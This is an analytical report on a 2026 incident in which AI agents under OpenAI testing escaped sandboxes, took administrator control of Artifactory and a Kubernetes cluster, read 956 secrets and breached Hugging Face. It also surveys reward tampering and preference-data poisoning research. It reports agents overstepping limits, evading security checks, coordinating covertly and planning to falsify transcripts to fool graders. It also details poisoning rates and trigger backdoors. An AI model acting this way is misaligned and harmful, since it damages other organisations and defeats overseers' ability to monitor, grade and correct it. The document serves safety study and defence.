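Meanwhile, on 13 July, agents had regained administrator rights over Artifactory and stolen the key it uses to sign logins. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the key in Artifactory's storage, where earlier agents had left it, and used it to make themselves administrators. Shutting down the agents that stole the key would not have prevented this, because the key remained in storage after their runs ended.

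Agents also escaped from an Artifactory container to the machine running it. From there they gained administrator rights over a cluster managed with Kubernetes, a program that starts and supervises containers on many machines. This gave them control of the cluster's control plane. The agents obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets manager, which stores passwords and keys, its identity service, which controls who may do what, and its continuous integration system, which automatically tests and builds code that engineers submit. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to silence the tool.

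The same monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, before most of the escalation that OpenAI has timed on that day. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were reading the secrets at 14:43 and had full control of the underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which connected the two incidents. OpenAI began a full rebuild of the cluster. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives, but on 29 July they found one more checkpoint from that family still in use.

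| Boundary | Date crossed in 2026 | Who noticed | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of agents from one another | 12 May | An internal OpenAI team, in late May | Training continued, and leaders of the July response were unaware of the board |
| No internet access from sandboxes | 26 May | The same team | OpenAI restricted requests through Artifactory on 5 and 6 July |
| Administrator rights on Artifactory | 26 June | Responders, 5 July, after the outage | OpenAI took Artifactory offline the same day |
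| No internet access, after the rebuild | 8 July | OpenAI reports no alert before 19 July | OpenAI cut outgoing traffic on 20 July |
| Sandbox and the virtual machine beneath it | 9 July | OpenAI reports no alert before 19 July | OpenAI required a stronger type of sandbox from 20 July |
| Hugging Face's production servers | 11 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July |
| Administrator rights on the rebuilt Artifactory | 13 July | OpenAI reports no alert before 19 July | OpenAI removed Artifactory from the sandbox service |
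| Administrator rights on the research cluster | 19 July | Monitoring tool, the same day | OpenAI stopped the tests and rebuilt the cluster |

Agents crossed four of these eight boundaries between 8 and 13 July, and OpenAI has not reported that any alert went off. The company already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors.

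### The trainer, the checkpoints and the reward systems

Control-plane rights would be most dangerous on the machines that hold rewards, checkpoints or the trainer. OpenAI does not say whether the agents reached any of these, and METR did not examine the 19 July break-in. The public record therefore does not show whether they did, which is the question that bears most directly on Shulman's argument.

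OpenAI describes the compromised cluster as one that supported its virtual machine environments, which weakly suggests that it ran sandboxes rather than training jobs. But the 956 secrets may have given access to other systems, and OpenAI names only a few of them. OpenAI also moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys, but a careful company would do this even if no intruder had come near the checkpoints.

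The evidence about the testing systems is much better. In an attempt that began on 9 July, agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache so that the machine they were supposed to attack would load the substitute. That would have let them run any command on the machine, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the substitute. METR similarly found that agents built easier versions of many test programs and stored them in the cache, but it never saw the agents succeed in getting one used.

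On 19 July, agents took over the connections to a live test target that other agents were also using. An agent captured the flag 34 minutes later, and OpenAI counts this in its timeline as solving the intended challenge. The score alone would not have shown that agents already controlled part of the test. OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the written records differ slightly. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, while METR found small trial alterations in about 7% of its transcripts.

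The agents interfered with test targets and the supply of software to sandboxes, but there is no public evidence that they altered a weight update, a stored reward or a checkpoint.

### The search for a better score

Both investigations trace the attack to the agents' efforts to pass ExploitGym. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that the longer they were allowed to work, the more likely they became to probe their sandbox and join the board.

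Within hours of starting the July board, agents had worked out how to derive the correct flags without carrying out the required attacks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flags, so they broke into another company to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it, and METR concludes that agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the derived flags.

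OpenAI's account of the break-in emphasises a search for solutions online, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The difference matters because an agent that studies the grader may go on to change it, whereas copying an answer leaves it intact. METR found groups of agents working on ways to replace the test program, falsify the record of their actions or interfere with the grading itself. Interfering with the grading would be reward tampering if it happened in training. None of the groups had found a general way to fool the grader by 13 July.

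Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own task, so a wish for a higher score does not explain everything that individual agents did. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% joined it. Agents that recognised the attack as out of scope joined anyway because they expected it to help the group's research and, METR thinks, because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and believes they carried the habit over to other settings.

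METR's conclusions about motive need some caution. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, even though instances of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

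### Similar incidents in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes another model that left its sandbox. OpenAI had built it to work by itself for very long periods. Staff asked it to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the public instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and published its work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

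In another test, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the machines that ran the evaluation, and deliberately evaded a security check that blocked it. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that tracks whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity.

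Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real organisations because the company had set up its evaluations incorrectly. According to METR, improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. The problem is therefore probably not limited to one model or company, though these cases provide little evidence about access to training systems.

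An incident on 20 September happened during a training run, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. It became part of a lawsuit that California filed against the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that an agent running on an internal research model left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, the training process may have kept changing the model until the reviewers intervened.

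California also claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company had made 27 of these incidents public. OpenAI itself reported the incidents to the state, and not all of them were successful attacks. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

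### Security lapses and a new kind of attacker

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, was weak. OpenAI accepts that it missed warnings, but stresses that this was the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authority. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also called it the first autonomous agent cyber attack, in a post quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

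The technical record is a better guide to the attack than California's or OpenAI's description, because each party benefits from its own version. Calling the attack foreseeable helps California's case, while calling it unprecedented makes OpenAI look less careless and advertises what its models can do. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins describing OpenAI's first announcement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

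Many of these failures are familiar from ordinary break-ins. Agents shared a login that gave them more access than their work required. Staff let a test continue after tracing suspicious activity to it, and restarted it before the people in charge understood what had happened. A stolen key was in storage that anyone on the service could read, and a machine in the cluster had a publicly known kernel flaw. OpenAI had also chosen to run the tests without its usual safeguards. It later found that the software and instructions from its public ChatGPT product can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

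OpenAI also had some warning that such an attack could happen. It restored access to its long-horizon model "several weeks" before 20 July, so it must have seen the model search for a way out of its sandbox, and paused it, before agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July.

In early July, OpenAI fixed the known flaw, removed the shared login from new jobs and rebuilt the service, but agents were back on the internet within about three hours of the restart. They then built a new message board using only the basic permissions needed to install packages. The earlier lapses do not explain why the repairs failed so quickly. Between 26 June and 13 July, agents exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory alone. A skilled human team might find as many, but it would rarely have hundreds of members working in parallel inside the network, as the agents did. Each new group of agents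 could also continue from the last group's notes.

The record therefore suggests that both poor decisions and the agents' own behavior contributed to the attack. The decisions gave the agents time and made their later steps easier, and stopping the test on 27 June would probably have prevented the July attack in the form it took. But the agents were persistent and cooperated with each other, so repairing one flaw at a time was not enough. OpenAI's conclusion about the remedy is close to California's complaint. OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and recommends narrow permissions, separation between systems and strong authentication, with several independent controls for each goal. By September, OpenAI already knew about this kind of attacker, so if a training run did continue for two hours after an alarm that month, the delay would be an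 ordinary failure to act on a warning.

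## Automatic graders and tampering with reward

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested, so their scores were not used to update their weights. Their habits came from earlier training, in which automatic graders scored their attempts and the trainer reinforced whatever scored well. During training, a flawed grader changes the model instead of just producing a wrong test result, and this can happen while the trainer and the rest of the cluster work as designed.

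### From a rollout to a reward

The simplest graders compare a model's answer with the correct one. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model is prompted to put its answer to a graph search problem inside a marked box, and the grader compares the box's contents with the true path. A grader for office tasks may check the final state of a spreadsheet or website.

Every grader reduces a rollout to one number, and anything the grader doesn't inspect has no effect on that number. The answer-matching grader gives the same reward to a model that searched the graph and to one that found the answer key in a stray file.

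The trainer uses the number in a rule that researchers call the policy gradient:

weight update = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the rollout

The last term is the direction to move the weights to make this rollout more likely. The baseline is usually the average reward for the same task, as in the earlier examples, and researchers call the reward minus the baseline the advantage. No term in the rule depends on how the model earned its reward.

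### A thousand attempts at an impossible task

Suppose a task is impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, and the model attempts it 1,000 times. In ten attempts, the model tampers with the grader and receives a reward of 1. The other 990 attempts are honest, fail, and receive 0. The average reward is 0.01, so each tampering attempt has an advantage of 0.99 and each honest one has an advantage of −0.01. The training algorithm, working as designed, then makes tampering more likely and honest work slightly less likely.

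| Outcome of 1,000 attempts | Average reward | Advantage of a tampering attempt | Advantage of an honest success | Advantage of an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task, no tampering | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Impossible task, 10 tamper | 0.01 | +0.99 | – | −0.01 |
| Solvable task, 500 succeed honestly, 10 tamper | 0.51 | +0.49 | +0.49 | −0.51 |

An impossible task is harmless if the model never tampers, because every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. On a solvable task, tampering gets the same advantage as honest success, but honest successes outnumber it fifty to one and mostly determine what the model learns. Tampering is most dangerous on tasks where honest work never succeeds, because it is then the only behaviour the trainer can reinforce.

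Some widely used versions of the rule also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the impossible task, the standard deviation is about 0.0995, so the division raises the advantage of tampering from 0.99 to about 9.95. This helps a model learn from a rare success, but the effect is the same when the success is fraudulent.

The habit of tampering grows slowly at first. If the model's only choice is whether to tamper, and it does so with probability *p*, the average training update towards tampering is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 0.0099 when *p* is 1%, 0.09 when it is 10% and 0.25 when it is 50%. Average reward would therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, much as it would if the model had learned to solve the task.

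### What OpenAI's training reinforced

After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of rollouts from past training and tests and found cases in which this had happened. One training task asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the original and check whether the outputs matched. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, and used the flaw to read and copy the program. The copy earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

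Another agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a specified last-updated time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. It also received a positive reward. This case resembles the arithmetic example because the agent could not finish the task with the means it was given. Neither agent needed to alter the grader, so both cases are reward hacking without reward tampering.

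OpenAI also measured trends over the runs that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. Cheating increased, as did the infrastructure probing mentioned earlier, which was especially common when tools or internet access did not work as expected. Agents communicated without authorisation about as often throughout, but the more serious forms of this, such as passing on data that others were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI counted these incidents retrospectively, so better detection late in a run is unlikely to explain the increases. But the figures are OpenAI's own, shown as charts for individual runs, and METR did not check them.

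Agents usually cheated in less dramatic ways than these two examples, by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that a user may want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to say in advance which ones training should punish.

The July test shows a similar pattern, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700. Impossibility may not be the only cause, because agents also work longer on hard tasks, and working longer itself makes misconduct more likely.

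### Why theorists expected tampering

Researchers predicted such behaviour years earlier, for agents that plan ahead to obtain as much reward as possible. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward that developers intend from the reward that an agent observes. They illustrate the difference with a grid on which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out. The observed reward is

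(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by walking onto a particular tile. At the start, the settings wrongly reward rocks. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can maximize observed reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it then observes a reward of 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

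Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams as a general way to find such incentives. The diagrams show decisions, rewards and other variables, with an arrow from each one to whatever it can affect. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. In a coding task, one path should run from the agent's commands through the repaired program to the reward. If the agent can also edit the grader, a second path runs through the grader's code. The method can rule out an incentive when no path exists, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

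The diagrams distinguish two forms of tampering. An agent may change the grader itself or the information the grader receives. A self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived changes the information, but not the program that rewards arrival. Groups of the July agents worked on both forms.

Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is to change what the agent tries to maximise. A standard agent maximises total future reward as the grader will compute it at the time. The redesigned agent judges every future state by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing from a later change to the settings. But an agent that foresees how different settings would change its later actions has a reason to protect the present settings, even against its developers. On the grid, this agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another version plans as if its present reward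 function would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

That result depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and rewards must depend only on the state of the world, not on the grader's current settings. The agent must also plan in the way the designers chose. A developer who trains a language model with policy gradients shapes its behaviour through rewards rather than writing its planning procedure, so the developer cannot simply install the remedy.

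*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that receives a large reward for a satisfactory outcome can't tell from its data whether its goal is the outcome or the sending of the reward, because the two always occur together. An advanced agent that concluded its goal was the sending of the reward would have a reason to take control of the reward and keep it. The argument applies to agents that learn a goal and plan for it in an unfamiliar environment, and it depends on several further assumptions. In a summary for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent that meets these conditions would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

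Ajeya Cotra, who later took part in METR's investigation of the July attack, made a related argument in 2022 about models trained on human feedback. When human evaluators make mistakes, a model can score higher by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest. A model that understood its situation would learn to aim for the score. Cotra assumed that developers would take only ordinary precautions, and she wrote her essay partly to argue for stronger ones.

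### Whether trained models want reward

All three arguments concern a model that pursues reward as a goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) disputed that training produces such models. Turner argued that reward in a policy-gradient system is a signal that strengthens whatever computations came before it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it. If the robot later learns about the button, training will not have reinforced any plans to press it. The robot may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead of rubbish.

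Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of other reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models raise a problem even within Turner's limits, because they have read a great deal about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore think about a grader from the first rollout, and training can strengthen those thoughts if they help. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not yet analysed models that start from such pretraining.

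A 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, directly examined whether a model does what its developers want or what its grader rewards. This is hard to study because the model's behaviour is the same in both cases whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards does not help much, since models often recognise the test and choose the answer that makes them look good.

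In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the first copy broke more promises than the second, that would suggest that beliefs about the grader matter more than beliefs about the leadership.

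The models were checkpoints from the training run of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, taken before any safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding tests on neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often in these tests too, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the checkpoints' preference changed much less during training.

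The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained separately to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified which was which. They could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one authority. The results concern coding tasks and checkpoints that OpenAI never released, so they don't show how far a finished product follows its grader.

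This evidence counts against the view that language models do not learn to aim to satisfy a grader's preferences. Part of Turner's claim could still be true, because the experiment does not show whether a model follows the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining, or pursues reward for its own sake. Following a grader's preferences is also a smaller step than rewriting the grader.

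### Harm without a wish for reward

Tampering with reward can do damage even when the AI does not intend to cheat. An agent that edits its grader while trying to repair a broken tool receives the same reinforcement as one that set out to cheat. Turner considered an AI that presses its reward button by chance while exploring early in training. The training update would then make it press the button again. He proposed keeping the button away from the AI until it can understand the effects of pressing it, which requires access control regardless of the AI's motives.

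A 2024 experiment by Anthropic, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether small dishonesties lead to large ones. The researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks it could game, progressing from flattery to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave it a new task and access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model altered that code in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. The result supports Turner in one respect, since the model almost always left an easily changed reward alone. But the experiment measured tampering before any reward could reinforce it. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a training run of a million rollouts would contain about 100 such attempts that training could reinforce.

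Anthropic reported a more realistic study in November 2025. Researchers chose coding tasks from the company's own training environments that they knew a model could exploit, and gave the model information about how to do so. After learning to cheat on these tasks, the model also misbehaved in unrelated situations and tried to sabotage safety research code. Because the researchers set up these conditions, the study shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehavior, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

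Højmark and colleagues found a possible link between cheating and responsiveness to the grader. They tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. Swapping the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour towards what the grader rewards by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. A model that learns to exploit one grader may therefore become more responsive to others, including those that measure its safety.

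One countermeasure, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable, so that the cheating it learns does not amount to disobedience. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects on behaviour elsewhere. It also leaves the flaw in the grader, so training still reinforces the exploit.

### Protecting the grader

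The most direct defence is to run the grader on a machine the sandbox cannot write to, and to let only the grader write to the reward store. In a causal influence diagram, this removes the arrow from the agent's commands to the grader's code. The July test offers some evidence that separation works. METR found agents that could edit or delete the logs inside their own containers but correctly concluded that the real record was elsewhere. The evidence is mixed, though, because METR also found small alterations in some transcripts.

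A grader can't be completely separated from the agent it grades, because it has to process the agent's output. A grader that runs the agent's code does so on its own machine, so it needs its own sandbox. A grader that reads the agent's text can be misled by it. Everitt and colleagues did not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents became more capable, so they looked for ways to remove the incentive to tamper with it.

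Developers also hide test answers from the model. This prevents simple copying, but each response from a checking tool reveals some information. Twenty yes-or-no replies can distinguish about a million possibilities. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. The July agents worked out the flags for their tasks without seeing any answer file. A developer can limit the number of checks and generate a fresh, unpredictable answer for each attempt, although the library task shows that a hidden answer is not safe if the machine storing it is not secure.

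Removing impossible tasks would eliminate cases where tampering is the only way to earn reward, but these tasks are hard to identify. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is about 37% (0.999^1000). A developer who discards every unsolved task will therefore also discard some of the hard ones from which a model could learn most. A known working solution is better evidence that a task is possible, but the environment can still break later, such as when a file disappears or a service stops responding. Developers could also reward a model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, but unless the grader can distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones, the model would learn to give up on the difficult ones.

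Because no developer can remove every flaw in advance, someone also has to examine the rollouts that scored well. This takes little work on a task that the model has always failed. In the example of 1,000 attempts, an auditor would need to read only the ten that received a reward. On the solvable task, the auditor would have to find the same ten among 510 rewarded attempts. The audit has to happen before the weight update. OpenAI discovered the library case in a retrospective review, after training had already reinforced the behaviour.

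An audit can also select for tampering that auditors miss. Suppose the auditors catch nine of the ten tampering attempts and change those rewards to 0. The average reward falls to 0.001, so the missed attempt has an advantage of 0.999. The total push towards tampering is about a tenth of what it was, but all of it now reinforces the kind the auditors missed.

OpenAI had not set up the transcript check that the July agents feared, so the agents were reacting only to the possibility of an audit. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to deceive the automated scorer, not a human reader. Some were less concerned about their written reasoning, though the imagined auditor might have read that too.

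OpenAI now plans to use additional reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour during training, and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a run. The thresholds could help staff discover a bad reward sooner. The reward models are also graders, so a model could learn to score well on them without behaving any better.

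## The human feedback pipeline

Developers train a reward model on people's judgements instead of writing its rules, so someone who alters those judgements can corrupt the model without touching its code or the machine it runs on. More people also handle the judgements than any other part of training, including workers at outside companies and, in some cases, members of the public.

### From a rater's choice to the weights

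Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model writes two answers, and a rating platform shows both to a rater, who picks the better one. The rater often works for a vendor, a company that recruits and pays raters on behalf of AI developers. The platform saves the prompt, the two answers and the choice as one row in a preference database. The developer trains the reward model on many such rows, then uses its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and adjust the language model's weights directly from the saved preferences.

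The reward model has to turn choices between two answers into a score for each. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, use the standard method, which relies on a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

probability that raters prefer *a* to *b* = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2.2 gives about 90%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding five points to every score would not change it.

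| Step | Who can alter the record | Whether anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Users, or raters who write their own prompts | Rarely, because safety data is supposed to contain harmful requests |
| Two answers | Whoever controls the model's server or the rating platform | Yes, if the developer kept its own copy |
| Choice | The rater, or someone using the rater's account | Only if another person judges the same pair |
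| Platform and vendor | Administrators, or an intruder with their passwords | Only if the developer can compare the delivery with an earlier copy |
| Preference database | The developer's engineers, data-cleaning programs, and AI agents with write access | Only if logs or signatures survive that the same people cannot edit |
| Reward model | Whoever runs its training or can replace the file | Tests reveal general damage but can miss a narrow exception |
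| Reinforcement learning | Whoever controls the reward store or the trainer | Only if testers happen to try the affected prompts |

Some developers use an AI system to suggest the rater's choice or to choose without a human rater. This removes the risk of a dishonest contractor, but one edit to the AI's instructions can shift every label at once. The answers under review may also contain text that misleads the AI rater. Human feedback also remains part of the chain because, as Baumgärtner and colleagues point out, the large models that act as raters have themselves been trained on it.

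### Reversing one label in a hundred

Suppose raters compare a good answer with a bad one many times, and 90% choose the good one. Training looks for the margin *m*, the good answer's score minus the bad one's, that makes these choices most probable. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave it. Writing σ for the logistic function, the average loss is

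−0.9 × ln σ(m) − 0.1 × ln(1 − σ(m))

This is smallest when σ(m) = 0.9, so the fitted margin is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2.

Careless raters do little harm. If a good answer would normally win 90% of comparisons and raters flip a random 20% of the labels, it wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and its score margin falls to ln(0.74 / 0.26), about 1.05. The good answer still scores higher, so reinforcement learning pushes the model toward it.

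Suppose 1% of the comparisons contain a trigger, such as an odd word in the prompt, and an attacker reverses their labels. The good answer's overall share is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 89.2%. When the trigger is present, however, the good answer wins only 10% of the time and the margin is −2.2. Reinforcement learning then favours the bad answer as strongly as it otherwise favours the good one.

| Labels | Good answer wins, overall | Margin on ordinary prompts | Margin with the trigger |
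|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Random 20% flipped | 74% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| All reversed on the 1% with the trigger | 89.2% | 2.2 | −2.2 |

In a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, chance alone would rarely move the overall share by 0.8 points. But the developer has no independent source for the original 90%, and agreement among raters varies by more than 0.8 points between topics. The example assumes, in the attacker's favour, that a reward model can fully learn the exception from a few hundred comparisons.

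### Experiments with dishonest raters

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took a public set of ratings that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful, added a trigger word to some of the prompts and reversed their labels. Before the attack, the smaller reward model scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in about 73% of test pairs. When the trigger was present, this fell to 42.5% with 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 comparisons) and to 28.2% with 5% poisoned. On prompts without the trigger it was still about 74%, so a standard test would have missed the attack.

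The language model was harder to corrupt. After reinforcement learning, the trigger brought out harmful answers only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, ten times the share that had broken the reward model. Poisoning 3% was enough when training ran over the prompts twice or the attacker kept to a single topic. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a harmful answer only after the model produces one, and by then the attacker can no longer choose or label the answers. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical in a real attack. Their set-up otherwise favoured the attacker, because nobody checked the labels and the developer used the same prompts for both stages of training. Model size made no clear difference, but both sizes tested were tiny by 2026 standards.

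In *Best-of-Venom*, reinforcement learning made the attack stronger. The attacker wanted the model to write more text praising or criticising a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. Baumgärtner and colleagues added poisoned preference pairs to two public datasets, making up 1% of one and 4.6% of the other, and trained a reward model based on Google's FLAN-T5 XL. On the second dataset, a clean reward model scored the attacker's answer above the answer raters had preferred in 22% of pairs on average. The poisoned one did so in 88%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. A larger FLAN-T5 model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. One round doubled the frequency of the text the attacker wanted in most of the experiments. The earlier result may differ because the attacker had a different goal. A model sometimes mentions a soft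 drink without any attack, which gives training something to reinforce, whereas safety training works directly against harmful answers.

Later work reports success with smaller shares of poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a backdoor in a model trained with DPO, and another in which reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. The attackers in the second experiment calculated which labels to reverse, which requires access to the dataset that a single rater would not have. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes a difficulty that remains even with such access, which is that a flipped label affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than a changed reward would.

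The software that processes the ratings can also be malicious. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, built a training tool that searched its user's dataset for comparisons about hate speech and reversed them. Reversing all of them lowered the accuracy of two small reward models from 65.7% to 59.1% and from 66.7% to 63.4%. A developer might notice the drop, but only by training on the same data with a different tool, which someone who relies on a ready-made tool is unlikely to do.

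### Attacks through ordinary users' votes

Companies also learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their products, which anyone with an account can press. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what one malicious user could do with these buttons. The attacker could choose the prompts and votes, but the model wrote all the answers, so the attacker asked questions that the model sometimes answered with a particular false answer, and voted for that answer.

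The main tests used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After the attack, this rose to 51% or 65%, depending on the version. In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of the attacked model's solutions contained an insecure setting that the attacker had promoted. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

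When a question offered no list of answers, the model mostly gave the answer it had known before instead of the false fact, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the ratings. When 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. The insecure setting was easier to promote, probably because the model already knew it and needed only to use it more often. Hillel and colleagues describe the results under DPO as comparable, but the rates they report are far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. They could not test the filters that a commercial developer may apply to votes.

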